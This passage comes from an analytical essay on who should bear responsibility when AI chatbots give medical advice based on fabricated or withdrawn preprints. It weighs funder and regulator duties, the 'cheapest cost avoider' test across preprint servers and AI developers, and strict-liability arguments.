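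### Duties set by funders and regulators

A funder can make checks a condition of a grant, for example by requiring researchers to share the data behind a medical preprint or to use a server that checks papers before posting. The funder pays for the checks, directly or through the grant. Such conditions might have exposed a trial like the Egyptian one if a grant had paid for it. They would not have stopped the bixonimania preprints, whose supposed funders included the fictional Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and they would not stop paper mills, which do not depend on research grants.

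A regulator could require any AI product that gives medical advice to look up the status of its sources and show it to users. This would make a voluntary standard like NISO's mandatory, and it would apply to companies that ignore requests from preprint servers. Developers would pay for this and probably pass the cost on. A rule limited to withdrawals would not have helped with the bixonimania papers, which stayed up for almost two years, but it might have if it had also required tools to disclose when a claim had only unreviewed sources.

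Such a rule could easily backfire. A company might find it cheaper to drop preprints than to check them, and small or free tools might stop answering medical questions that they handle well. The European Union's new product liability rules may create a milder incentive by making developers pay for some injuries without requiring a particular method of preventing them.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

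Legal scholars sometimes assign responsibility to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. By this test, authors should be responsible for invented data, since they can avoid inventing it without any extra work. But punishment does not deter an author who uses a false name, so others have to act as well.

A server is best placed to check whatever is already fixed when it posts a paper, such as whether the authors and their university exist and whether the methods section admits that the work is made up. It can do this once for every later reader. Ten minutes of expert time costs a little over $8 at $50 an hour. If ten AI companies each did the same check, the total would be more than $80.

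A developer is best placed to check anything that changes later or depends on the question. Only the developer can see what the user asked and which passage the model relied on, and control how certain the answer sounds. Preprints.org is therefore right to leave the handling of different types of source to developers. Its description of its own role as basic screening is less convincing, at least for medical papers, because the easiest way to stop these two was for somebody at the server to read them.

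The test works less well for withdrawals, which require several parties to act. The server has to mark the paper, Crossref has to pass the information on, and the developer has to look it up. If any of them fails, the others' work is wasted, so it makes little sense to ask which could act with the least effort.

The strongest objection to the test is that it can be unfair. arXiv's moderators check papers cheaply because they are unpaid. The test would therefore give them more work, while companies that earn money from AI systems' answers would do less. Servers could reduce this unfairness by doing the checks and having AI developers pay for them.

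Payment does not fully answer the objection, though. Strict liability makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics of a book on accident law, the legal theorist Gregory Keating denies that strict liability merely puts a price on harm. He treats it as a response to a "conditional wrong". On this view, a company may run a risky business only if it compensates the people it injures. Keating is not writing about chatbots, but the idea applies to them. A patient misled by a chatbot has a complaint against the company that supplied the answer, even if a volunteer at a preprint server could have prevented the injury for $8.
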